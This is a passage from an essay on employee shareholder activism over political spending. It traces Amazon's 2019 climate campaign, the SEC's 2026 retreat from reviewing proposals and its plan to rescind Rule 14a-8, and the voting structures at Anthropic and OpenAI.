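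The group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, published a letter in April 2019 urging Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, and the board to adopt the proposal. More than 7,600 employees had signed by the annual meeting on 22 May, and the total later passed 8,000. In the letter, they criticized Amazon's political donations as well as its emissions, noting that in 2018 the company had donated to 68 members of Congress who had always voted against climate legislation.

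The board opposed the proposal, but the two main firms that advise investors on voting supported it, and it got about 30 percent of the vote. Emily Cunningham, a designer at Amazon, presented it at the meeting and asked Bezos to come on stage to hear her, but he stayed backstage.

The employees then planned a walkout for 20 September. They demanded zero emissions by 2030, no contracts to help oil companies extract more oil, and no money for politicians and lobbyists who deny climate change. The day before the walkout, Bezos announced an order for 100,000 electric delivery vans and the Climate Pledge, which committed Amazon to net zero carbon emissions by 2040. When reporters asked about political donations, he said he would take a hard look at whether any went to active climate deniers, but he didn't promise to end such donations.

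The employees probably deserve a good deal of credit for the timing of the pledge and some for its contents. Amazon must have been negotiating for that many vans well before the walkout was announced, but the employees' proposal and letter had already been public for months. Their political demand achieved much less. Bezos offered to look into the donations, but no spending changed.

One reason may be that the shareholder proposal covered only a climate report, so when the employees brought up political donations, they couldn't cite the support of 30 percent of shareholders. A separate proposal on political spending might have given them that support.

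The proposal gave the campaign a fixed date and investors a reason to discuss the issue with Amazon. It also gave cautious colleagues a modest request to sign, since asking for a report sounds less hostile than threatening to walk out. It offered the organisers little personal protection, and Amazon fired two of them, including Cunningham, the following year.

### The SEC steps back

When Amazon's employees filed, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal would ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter confirming that the staff wouldn't object. The law didn't require companies to ask, and the staff could refuse, but companies generally followed the staff's view.

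On 17 November 2025, SEC staff stopped answering most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals, citing a backlog after a government shutdown. For the 2026 season, they offered a letter of no objection to any company that stated it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, but they did not check whether it had one. They stopped sending those letters too on 14 August 2026, as Keel and colleagues recount.

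Meta excluded no proposals in 2026, and Alphabet filed one exclusion notice, the same as in 2025. But Amazon benefited from the change, Glass Lewis reports. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals. The SEC's staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

A shareholder who thinks an exclusion is unlawful can still sue. Shareholders filed six lawsuits in the 2026 season, and by April five had ended in settlements that put the proposals on the ballot, according to As You Sow. The CPA's partners also got a company they had sued to adopt part of their model. But an engineer with $2,000 of stock won't want to hire a securities lawyer against her employer, so she would probably need an advocacy group or pension fund to file with her or instead of her.

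An employee shareholder would also find it harder to reach other investors. Shareholders could previously post memos supporting a proposal on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. The SEC now allows this only for those with at least $5 million of stock. Some senior researchers at frontier labs may qualify, but a typical employee would have to publish her case elsewhere.

### The plan to abolish the rule

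On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8 and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own rules. The SEC's first reason, given in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), is that it thinks Congress never gave it the power to make the rule. It also says that the original justifications have weakened or never proved true, that the rule forces it to make judgements about state law, and that the rule has kept states and companies from developing their own systems.

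Opponents think those systems would leave shareholders with very little. In *Lobby Day*, the investor advocate McRitchie (2026) points out that boards can often change a company's bylaws without asking shareholders. The SEC expects companies to save $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, which is a trivial sum for Amazon or Meta. McRitchie objects that the SEC puts no dollar value on anything shareholders would lose.

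The evidence he cites for the benefits is less useful for political disclosure. One study found that a company's shares rose by an unusual 1.3 percent when a governance proposal passed. Governance proposals concern things like how shareholders elect directors, so the study doesn't show that a report on super PACs would benefit anyone financially. The opponents' better argument is that shareholders own the company and can cheaply ask what it does with their money by adding a page to a document it already sends out. Neither argument addresses the SEC's legal point, which a court may have to settle.

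After rescission, an employee could still try to raise a proposal at the shareholder meeting if state law and the bylaws allowed it. But most shareholders vote in advance by proxy, and a second proposed change would let management cast those votes on proposals missing from its proxy card. A shareholder could prevent this for her own shares by ticking a box. If she didn't, management would vote them, presumably against the employee's proposal. The SEC's full proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), considers reversing that default as an alternative.

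In 2026, a proposal for a worker-oriented advisory council on AI at Amazon got 0.001 percent of the vote. Even a bad proposal would usually get more than that on a ballot sent to millions of shareholders, so this one may not have been on Amazon's proxy card.

Public comments on the SEC's plan closed on 20 November. As of 1 December the commission had not held a final vote, but it could do so before the 2027 meetings. McRitchie wants Congress to hold hearings first, and wants the current rule to apply to proposals already filed. Employees planning to file for 2027 should probably meet the usual deadline and have another plan ready.

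### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Rule 14a-8 doesn't apply to private companies, so until recently no one could use it at OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic went public on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its employees can now file proposals, but the SEC is trying to remove that right, and employees have almost no chance of winning a vote that the founders oppose.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, sets out five classes of stock.

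| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters |

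The trust is a separate body of up to five trustees, meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders therefore can't choose the whole board, even though they control the general vote.

A proposal on political spending would go to the general vote. According to the filing, the votes of people who buy Class A shares will usually not affect the result. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their actual majority is larger than 50.1 percent.

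A disclosure proposal might still pass if the founders are divided. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). For example, suppose three of the seven founders support the proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60 percent of Class A votes are in favour, 60 percent of the Class F votes are too, and the proposal passes. Employees would then be lobbying individual founders, who don't all give to the same political causes, instead of thousands of investors. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, but that could take decades.

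Anthropic's employees also get their own votes through Class E, which is very unusual. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes these as votes on "specified protections". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That could give staff some influence over who controls Anthropic, but it doesn't let them vote on the company's donations.

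Ownership rules may also delay a proposal. Someone who first got voting shares when Anthropic listed can't meet even the one-year ownership test until November 2027, though longer-serving staff could argue that the shares they held before the listing count. Most of the pension funds that usually file the CPA's proposal will have to wait as long, so the first serious proposal at Anthropic may not come until its 2028 meeting.

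### What employee shareholders could use instead

Anthropic's staff could ask for the disclosures the CPA recommends without a shareholder vote, by writing to the trustees, who choose most of the directors but don't run the company. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trustees can't order Anthropic to publish the terms of its gifts to Public First Action, but they can ask the directors they elected why it hasn't.

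Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over that balance if they jointly own at least 2 percent of the company. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2 percent. At the $88.91 closing price on 20 November, that would be about 22,500 shares, and a handful of early employees could probably pool that many. They would probably lose a case about political donations, because courts give directors wide discretion over such decisions. Even so, a letter from shareholders who can sue may get a more careful reply than a petition.

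OpenAI's employees have fewer options. Sam Altman said in September that the company wouldn't list in 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that he wanted to put AI safety and alignment first. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but the $2 million alternative doesn't apply because the company isn't listed. Two percent of OpenAI was worth $10 billion even at its 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

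Delaware also lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose. The state narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, and private companies often ask employees to waive it when they accept stock. Anyone at OpenAI considering a request can first check her stock agreement for a waiver.

OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's board, so employees could press the nonprofit to require political disclosure. It is unclear how much power the nonprofit would keep if OpenAI went public. A critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure hurt OpenAI's valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement that preserved the nonprofit's control.

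Employees may have their best chance of winning disclosure in the months before a listing. OpenAI will then be writing its charter and describing its risks to investors, and it won't want a public quarrel with its researchers. Staff could ask it to adopt the CPA's model as company policy before it sells any shares, and to extend the policy to top executives' gifts above a threshold such as $1 million. Investor proposals wouldn't normally cover these gifts, but executives can agree to disclose them.
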